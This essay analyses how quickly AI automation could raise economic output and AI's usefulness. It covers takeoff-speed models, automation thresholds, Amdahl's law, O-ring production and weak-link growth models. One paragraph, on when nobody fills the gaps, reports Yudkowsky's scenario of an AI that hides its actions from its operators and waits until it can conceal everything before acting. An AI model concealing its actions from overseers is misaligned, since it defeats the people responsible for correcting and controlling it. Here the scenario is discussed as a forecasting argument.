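The period Davidson measures ends only when AI can do every task, so the result depends on the thresholds of the hardest tasks, about which least is known. The table compares two distributions of thresholds that are hard to tell apart at first. In one, thresholds are spread evenly up to a limit. In the other, which has a long tail, the share of tasks AI still can't do halves every two years.

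| Years after reaching 20% | Even spread up to a limit | Long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 43% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 100% | 80% |
| 6 | 100% | 90% |
| 8 | 100% | 95% |

For the first two years, the two curves stay within about four percentage points of each other. One then reaches 100% in two more years, while the other takes more than ten more years to reach 99% and never reaches 100%.

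*GATE* uses the first shape. The automated share stays at its starting value, f₀, until effective compute comes within Δ orders of magnitude of the amount needed for full automation. After that,

automated share = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (orders of magnitude crossed) / Δ.

With f₀ = 5% and Δ = 4, ten times more compute adds nothing to the share before that point and about 24 percentage points after it. The share never jumps, but its growth rate changes abruptly there. The last tenth of tasks takes no more compute growth than any tenth before it. Epoch AI chose this formula for simplicity, and the model can use any other curve. Users can also vary Δ, because its value is very uncertain.

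A task's threshold in *GATE* also depends on how much one is willing to pay to run the model. A model trained with too little compute for a task can sometimes still do it by using more compute on each attempt, up to a limit. The hardest tasks within reach are therefore expensive at first and become cheaper as larger models arrive. Davidson thought that this extra compute per attempt could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

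Korinek and Suh consider both a limit on task complexity and a long tail of increasingly complex tasks. Their case for a limit is that the human brain has finite computing capacity, so the tasks it performs can't be infinitely complex. This implies that some finite amount of computation is enough, but not that developers will soon know how to use it. A long tail could also reflect choice, since a society may reserve some of the work of judges, priests or lawmakers for people. AI could then be capable of every task while automation remained incomplete.

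New kinds of work need not lengthen the tail. Korinek and Suh divide jobs into tasks much smaller than those in the O\*NET database. On this view, new jobs mostly combine existing elementary tasks, with the same thresholds. Writing prompts for AI, for example, was a new job, but it combined existing tasks such as deciding what one wants, writing it down and judging the result.

The aggregate rises smoothly in each of these scenarios, but the path of wages depends heavily on the shape of the tail. In the scenarios with a limit, wages collapse before AI has automated everything, after about three years in the five-year scenario. With a long enough tail and slow enough automation, wages can rise forever, because the remaining tasks keep human labour scarce. In the long-tail scenario, the share of tasks left to people is set to fall by 1% a year, and both wages and output grow. In the mixed scenario,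 wages collapse during a burst of automation and start to recover around the ninth year, once investment in machines has caught up.

### How the estimates look in 2026

Investment has grown faster than Davidson assumed. In 2023, he estimated that spending on AI hardware and software was in the tens of billions of dollars a year. In his model, spending accelerates once AI can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, and global spending on computing then doubles about every three years. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which reruns the model with newer data, reports that investors were expected to put hundreds of billions into AI in 2025. Even allowing for differences in what the two figures count, this growth is much faster than doubling every three years.

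In the updated run, AI capable of automating the whole economy is likely to arrive by 2030, compared with around 2040 in the original. An earlier date also limits how wide the gap can be. If AI could not yet do 20% of tasks at the start of 2025 and can do all of them by the end of 2030, it has to cross the gap within six years. At a steady one order of magnitude a year, the gap can be at most six orders of magnitude wide, but it could be wider if AI research speeds up. *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, by contrast, gives five arguments for later dates than Davidson's.

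Early investment may make the crossing start sooner but take longer. In many of the fastest runs of Davidson's model, developers moved a much larger share of the world's chips to one training run while AI was crossing the gap. If they have already done this before AI reaches 20%, they can't speed up the crossing in the same way. The original model could therefore have dates that are too late and a median crossing that is too short.

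It is also unclear whether AI has reached the 20% starting point. In the MIT study of paid work, leading models met the minimum standard on well over 20% of tasks by 2024, but the study tested self-contained examples, not what companies could readily automate. Davidson expected the share of tasks that AI can perform to be hard to measure.

The MIT data give a rough check on the pace. At the measured rate of improvement, a group of tasks with a 20% success rate would take nearly nine years to reach 90%. That is close to Davidson's eight to 12 years without help from AI, and much longer than his median of about three years with it. This only weakly supports his slower figures, because a rising success rate on given tasks is different from a growing share of tasks that AI can automate. It also provides little evidence about the feedback, which had hardly begun in the period the study covers.

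Later forecasters have not found a firmer basis for such estimates. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how fast AI could improve its own software. In December 2025, it added a disclaimer that it relies substantially on intuitive judgment, because there isn't enough evidence to settle the matter by extrapolation.

Epoch AI's capability index has risen steadily since September 2024, with no sign that the feedback has taken hold. But Davidson's simulations show that such a sign might come late. In the median case, the efficiency of algorithms takes 2.9 years to double when full automation is ten years away, 2.4 years when it is five years away, 1.2 years when it is two years away, and about ten weeks when it is one year away.

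## When usefulness is not a sum over tasks

Davidson weighted each task by its economic value in 2020, when people still did nearly all cognitive work. Those weights go out of date once AI takes over some tasks, because the value of doing one task often depends on whether somebody can do the others. The averaging argument shows that the aggregate rises gradually, but it extends to usefulness only if the values of separate tasks roughly add up. They do when the work is translating a thousand unrelated letters, but not when it is designing an aircraft, because a perfect wing is worth little without an engine.

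### People fill the gaps

Suppose a scientific project consists of 100 tasks of equal length, all of them necessary. If AI had to work alone, the project would be worth nothing until AI could do all 100, however widely the tasks' thresholds were spread. In practice, AI might do the five tasks it can while people do the other 95, and later do 15 while people do 85. They finish the project in both cases, and AI takes over the work gradually.

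Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that people would fill the gaps in this way. Ngo therefore expected a gradual effect, while Yudkowsky expected little effect on GDP until AI could bypass the human economy. Until then, Yudkowsky said, people would take the profits from industries that were "mostly human plus one thing that pre-AGI does" and attempt nothing more ambitious. He thought entirely new achievements would require many different abilities that people lack, and that AI would not have enough of them until late in its development.

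Ngo and Yudkowsky could both be right. If AI does its five tasks instantly, the project takes 95% of the original time, so the same people finish about 5% more projects a year. If AI does 15 tasks instantly, they finish about 18% more. The gain is gradual, as Ngo expected, and small at first, as Yudkowsky expected.

### The last tenth of a job

Davidson's formula for the speed-up of AI research, 1 / (1 − a), applies to any job in which AI instantly does a fraction a of the work and people do the rest at their old pace. Computer engineers know it as Amdahl's law. The table shows the speed-up if a rises by ten percentage points every year.

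| Years | Share of the job AI does | Speed of the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2 |
| 8 | 80% | 5 |
| 9 | 90% | 10 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 20 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 100 |
| 10 | 100% | no limit |

Over the first nine years, the speed rises from 1 to 10, an average of one unit a year. It then rises by 90 units in about 11 months, which puts it about 89 years ahead of trend. That is close to a large discontinuity on AI Impacts' scale, even though the share of the job that AI does has risen at a constant rate.

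The speed rises less sharply near the end if the hardest tasks take longer to automate. If the share left to people halves every two years, as in the earlier long-tail example, the speed doubles every two years and never surges. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) finds an even slower finish in a model where data improves automated tasks and also helps to automate new ones. Even when automation is eventually complete, the share of tasks left to workers shrinks in the long run only as a power of time. If that share fell as 1/t, for example, the speed given by the formula would rise linearly. Growth still explodes in the model when the economy can keep accumulating capital, so a slow finish to automation doesn't rule out a surge in output.

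Christiano also defines a slow takeoff in terms of output. In *Takeoff speeds*, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. If the formula applied to the whole economy and *a* increased evenly from zero to 100%, with no other source of growth, his prediction would come true whenever the increase took at least four years. Whether takeoff was slow would therefore still depend on the spread of thresholds and the speed of progress, even though output would not be a sum over tasks.

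### What limits the surge

No real job speeds up without limit, partly because AI needs time too. If it works k times as fast as people, the speed of the whole job is

1 / ((1 − a) + a/k).

With k = 10, the job goes 1.8 times as fast when AI does half of it, 5.3 times as fast at 90%, and ten times as fast at 100%. Automating the last tenth of the job still adds more speed than automating the first nine tenths, but the total speedup can't exceed tenfold. The cost of running AI can set a similar limit.

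Some steps take a fixed time whoever does them. Wheat needs months to grow, and a medical trial can take two years. If such waiting makes up a tenth of the original time, the job can never go more than ten times as fast. In a 2021 discussion of *Takeoff speeds* with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time. If the whole process takes a year, cutting the design time from a day to an hour shortens the process by about 0.3%.

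People can also settle for a product that doesn't require a task AI can't yet do, such as factory-made shoes instead of handmade ones. They then get some of the gains sooner, because they don't have to wait until AI can do everything the original product required.

Handing work back and forth between people and AI has the opposite effect. Suppose a job has ten steps that take a person six minutes each, and whenever AI takes over, someone spends six minutes instructing it and checking the result. If AI can do only the odd-numbered steps, each handover takes as much time as it saves, so AI saves no time even though it can do half the job. Once it learns step 2, it can do steps 1 to 3 in one go, which saves 12 minutes. Learning steps 4, 6 and 8 in turn saves another 12 minutes each, and learning step 10 saves six. AI then saves 54 of the original 60 minutes, all of them gained with the last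 five steps it learned.

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) build a theory around such unbroken runs of AI steps, which they call chains. In their model, steady improvements in AI quality produce uneven gains in productivity. Their data support the idea. Steps done by AI tend to occur together, and a step is more likely to go to AI if a neighboring step does. Jobs in which the steps suited to AI are scattered use less AI. Unlike the scatter in the averaging argument, this scatter concerns the order of steps within a job, and it delays usefulness.

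### Jobs whose tasks multiply

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model of production in which one bad component can ruin the whole product. Economists call it the O-ring model, after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. If qᵢ is the quality of task i, from 0 to 1, the value of the product is proportional to

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

If the qualities of tasks multiply, as token accuracies do in the ten-token answers scored all or nothing, ten tasks each done at 90% quality give a product worth only 35% of a perfect one. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas thinks most real production works like this to some degree.

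Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that when a machine takes over one task, a worker can spend more of her limited time on the others, which they call the focus mechanism. Suppose a worker has two tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day she spends on it. If she divides the day equally, the output is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of a perfect one. Now a machine takes over one task and does it at 40% quality, below her 50%. She spends the whole day on the other task and does it perfectly, so the output is worth 0.4 × 1 = 40%.

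A machine can therefore be useful before it does a task as well as the person it works with. The second task is harder to take over because the machine would replace someone who does nothing else. Ignoring the savings on her wages, the machine would have to do that task perfectly to be worth using. Focus makes it economical to automate the first tasks earlier and the last ones later, even if AI is equally good at all of them.

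*Automation Enables Specialization* reports a field experiment with supermarket cashiers that supports the claim that automating one task raises effort on the rest. The cashiers scanned goods and collected payment. When they scanned faster, they took longer over payments, which suggests that effort on one task made effort on the other harder. The researchers rotated the cashiers between this job and a redesigned one, and the reported results fit the prediction. However, scanning groceries is simple work, and a radiologist may not get much better at talking to patients just because she has more time for it.

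Gans and Goldfarb also show that firms may automate several tasks at once even if the machines improve smoothly. Suppose a perfect product is worth $100, and its value is proportional to the quality of each of two tasks. Two people each do one task at 50% quality, so the product is worth $25. A machine for either task costs $30 per product. Even a perfect machine for one task would add only $25 of value, so, ignoring wages, buying just one never pays. Buying two pays once their quality passes about 92%, when the product is worth $85 and the machines cost $60. A tiny improvement across that threshold takes the firm from no automation to full automation and more than triples the product's value.

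The firm's profit does not jump, because the extra $60 of value is exactly what the machines cost. If the machines were free, the firm would adopt both as soon as their quality passed 50%, and the value of the product would rise smoothly from $25. In this example, cheaper AI makes the jump in output smaller.

Gans and Goldfarb warn that measures of a job's exposure to AI usually add up the exposure of its individual tasks, and so overstate how many workers AI will displace when the tasks depend on each other. A(c) is also a sum over tasks. It correctly measures how many tasks AI can do, but a job in which AI can do 90% of the tasks may employ as many people as before. Those people may even earn more, because each task they still do affects the value of a better product.

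### Economies with weak links

For a whole economy, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, combine the amounts Yᵢ that the various tasks produce. With equal weights, their formula is

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the scarcest ones, the weak links, hold back the total. For two tasks and σ = 1/2, the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If each task produces 10 units, Y is 5, and unlimited output from the first would raise Y only to 10.

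More generally, suppose AI supplies without limit a group of tasks that account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so at σ = 0.5 an unlimited supply of it would raise GDP by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti also consider all cognitive labour, which they take to be a third of GDP. At σ = 0.3, the value they prefer, an unlimited supply would raise GDP by less than a fifth. At σ = 0.5, GDP would rise by half, and at σ = 0.75 it would more than triple. Because the result depends so heavily on σ, the formula can't give a reliable estimate without good evidence of σ's value.

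The rise in GDP also depends on what the freed workers do. The calculation for cognitive labour leaves everyone else's work unchanged. If the cognitive workers took over half of the remaining human work and were as good at it as the people already there, GDP would rise by almost half instead of less than a fifth. The next table compares the two assumptions for a simple economy in which people start out doing every task equally well and σ is 0.3.

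| Share of tasks AI supplies without limit | Output if freed workers stop working | Output if they take on the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 720 times |

The figures in the last column are larger by a factor of exactly 1/(1 − a), because when AI does 90% of the tasks, ten times as many people are available for each remaining task. Retraining would take time, and some accountants may never become good electricians, so the actual gain should lie between the two columns. In both columns, the last few percent of tasks matter far more than the first few.

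In their full simulations, Jones and Tonetti let workers move but assume that machines improve gradually, at a speed estimated from past automation. In US private business, machines have improved at their tasks by at least 3.6 percentage points a year more than people have. Yet most productivity growth since 1950 came from automating new tasks. If businesses had stopped doing that in 1950 while existing machines kept improving, at least 87% of the growth would have been lost.

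If AI continues that pattern, growth rises from about 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. The model no longer applies at that point, but it does predict the surge beforehand. The surge happens only if AI can eventually do every essential task. If a small share of those tasks always needs people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a percent a year.

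The weak-link model therefore predicts a delay in every case, and a late surge only if the last weak links disappear. We could not tell from past growth whether that surge would come. In the slower simulation, the paths with and without permanent weak links look the same for 75 years.

These forecasts depend on a shaky measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in each decade, a step they call heroic. If the true rate of automation was half the rate in ChatGPT's answers, the estimated gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. They also mark the March 2026 version of the paper as preliminary.

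Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links, which economists regard as a serious limit on growth. When AI overcomes them also matters. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth in 2040 at 13% in Jones's fastest scenario but predicts at least 30%, mainly because its author expects automation to happen earlier.

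### When nobody fills the gaps

Christiano had argued that somebody would first build a slightly worse AGI, which would already transform the world. Yudkowsky answered that a system with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. He asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. This is a fair challenge to the idea that impact always rises in proportion to technology. But an AI system that lacks one skill can often work with a person who has it, while a company that lacks one idea can't usually borrow it from a rival. By the 1/(1 − a) formula, a system that does 95% of a job makes it go 20 times as fast.

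The formula doesn't apply if people are unable or unwilling to do the rest. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that wants to hide its actions from its operators. If it could hide only 95% of what it was doing, it would wait, because nobody would knowingly hide the other 5% for it. It would act once it could hide everything, so a smooth rise in its ability to hide its actions could produce a sudden change in behaviour. This is also how he could expect world GDP to stay on trend until an abrupt end.

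Harm can require fewer abilities than benefit. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that when a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, damaging one link can do great harm. He gives the example of a criminal who uses AI with superhuman programming skills to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The same AI might add little to GDP, because other tasks would still hold the economy back. This kind of harm can therefore arrive as soon as AI crosses a single threshold, even while weak links delay the benefits.

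### A few tasks worth more than the rest

Even if the values of tasks add up, the total can jump when a few tasks are worth far more than the others. A commenter on the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky accepted that progress looks smoother in broad fields than in narrow ones, because jumps in the parts average out. But the commenter thought the importance of inventions was heavy-tailed, meaning a few matter enormously, so a correctly weighted average would still be quite jumpy. The Manhattan Project might look like a small step in an average over all branches of military technology, but the branch it transformed mattered far more than most.

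Whether adding more tasks makes the total smoother depends on how quickly the tasks' values fall off. With the 1/k weights of the earlier hundred-skill example, the top task accounts for 19% of the value, but in a list of a million tasks it would account for only 7%. If the values fall off as 1/k² instead, the top task accounts for about 61% even in a very long list, and the effective number of tasks never exceeds about 2.5.

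Judging by wages, values are less concentrated than this, since no single occupation receives a large share of all pay. But a wage reflects what a task is worth to an employer today, and automating the task can have a very different effect. Suppose AI research accounts for 0.1% of wages. When AI can do all of it, the aggregate rises by 0.1 percentage points, too little to notice on a plot. But if automating this research makes capability improve three times as fast, AI reaches every remaining threshold in a third of the time.

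The aggregate doesn't jump in this example, but it rises three times as fast wherever thresholds are equally dense. A plot of the aggregate against capability would not show this change, because it is in how fast capability grows. Premise 3, that no single task carries much weight, would still be true of the aggregate, but it would not account for the most important task.

Dividing AI research into many smaller tasks makes this change more gradual, as in Davidson's model. But if each task depends on the rest, the last few still have the largest effect, unless a shortage of chips limits the speed first.

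### Uneven skills and valuable thresholds

AI Impacts considers another way useful abilities might arrive suddenly. A machine can replace a person at a task only once it is good enough in every respect, and by then it is probably much better than the person in some. For example, self-driving cars that are safe enough for every road might be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety might jump when those cars became common.

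AI Impacts replies that one kind of process often replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. It adds that people can usually use a machine's strengths before the machine takes over the task. Drivers already rely on computers to find the way, so self-driving cars won't suddenly improve navigation. AI Impacts admits that people can't use every machine skill this way. For example, a human driver can't use the quick reactions of a computer that can't drive safely.

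The reply is convincing for skills that people can separate from the rest of the job, such as finding a route or drafting a contract. It is weaker for speed and scale. If AI can write a thousand contracts an hour but a lawyer has to approve each one, the firm can only produce contracts as fast as the lawyer approves them. Once the AI can do the approval too, the firm gains all of that speed at once. This jump is the last step of the 1/(1 − a) formula, and people's help before that point doesn't make it smaller.

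The other argument concerns payoff thresholds, such as the point at which the boat can reach the next island. AI Impacts answered that developers spend more to reach a valuable threshold, until the cost offsets much of the gain. It thinks progress is more likely to be smooth in value for money than in technical performance. The firm with the two machines fits this pattern, since its output jumped but its profit did not.

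This answer works best when developers can see the threshold in advance and each unit remains expensive. Both conditions may fail for AI. Few developers will pay to cross a threshold that nobody has noticed. Unlike a fast gun, a trained model costs little to copy. Developers may spend a hundred times more on training it, but if several of them succeed, competition can push the price down towards the cost of running it. Buyers then get a sudden improvement in value for money. The answer also does little to address worries about power, because a country facing a new weapon has to worry about what it can do, even if it was expensive for its effect.

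AI Impacts concludes that cheap copying can amplify a jump but not start one, because each new program usually replaces a slightly worse one that people have already copied just as widely. A new audio player, for example, replaces one that was nearly as good. A system that can do 99% of a job may be just as close technically to one that can do all of it. But if people still have to do the last 1%, the number of people available limits how much work the copies can finish, however many copies there are. Each additional copy of a system that does the whole job adds a full worker.
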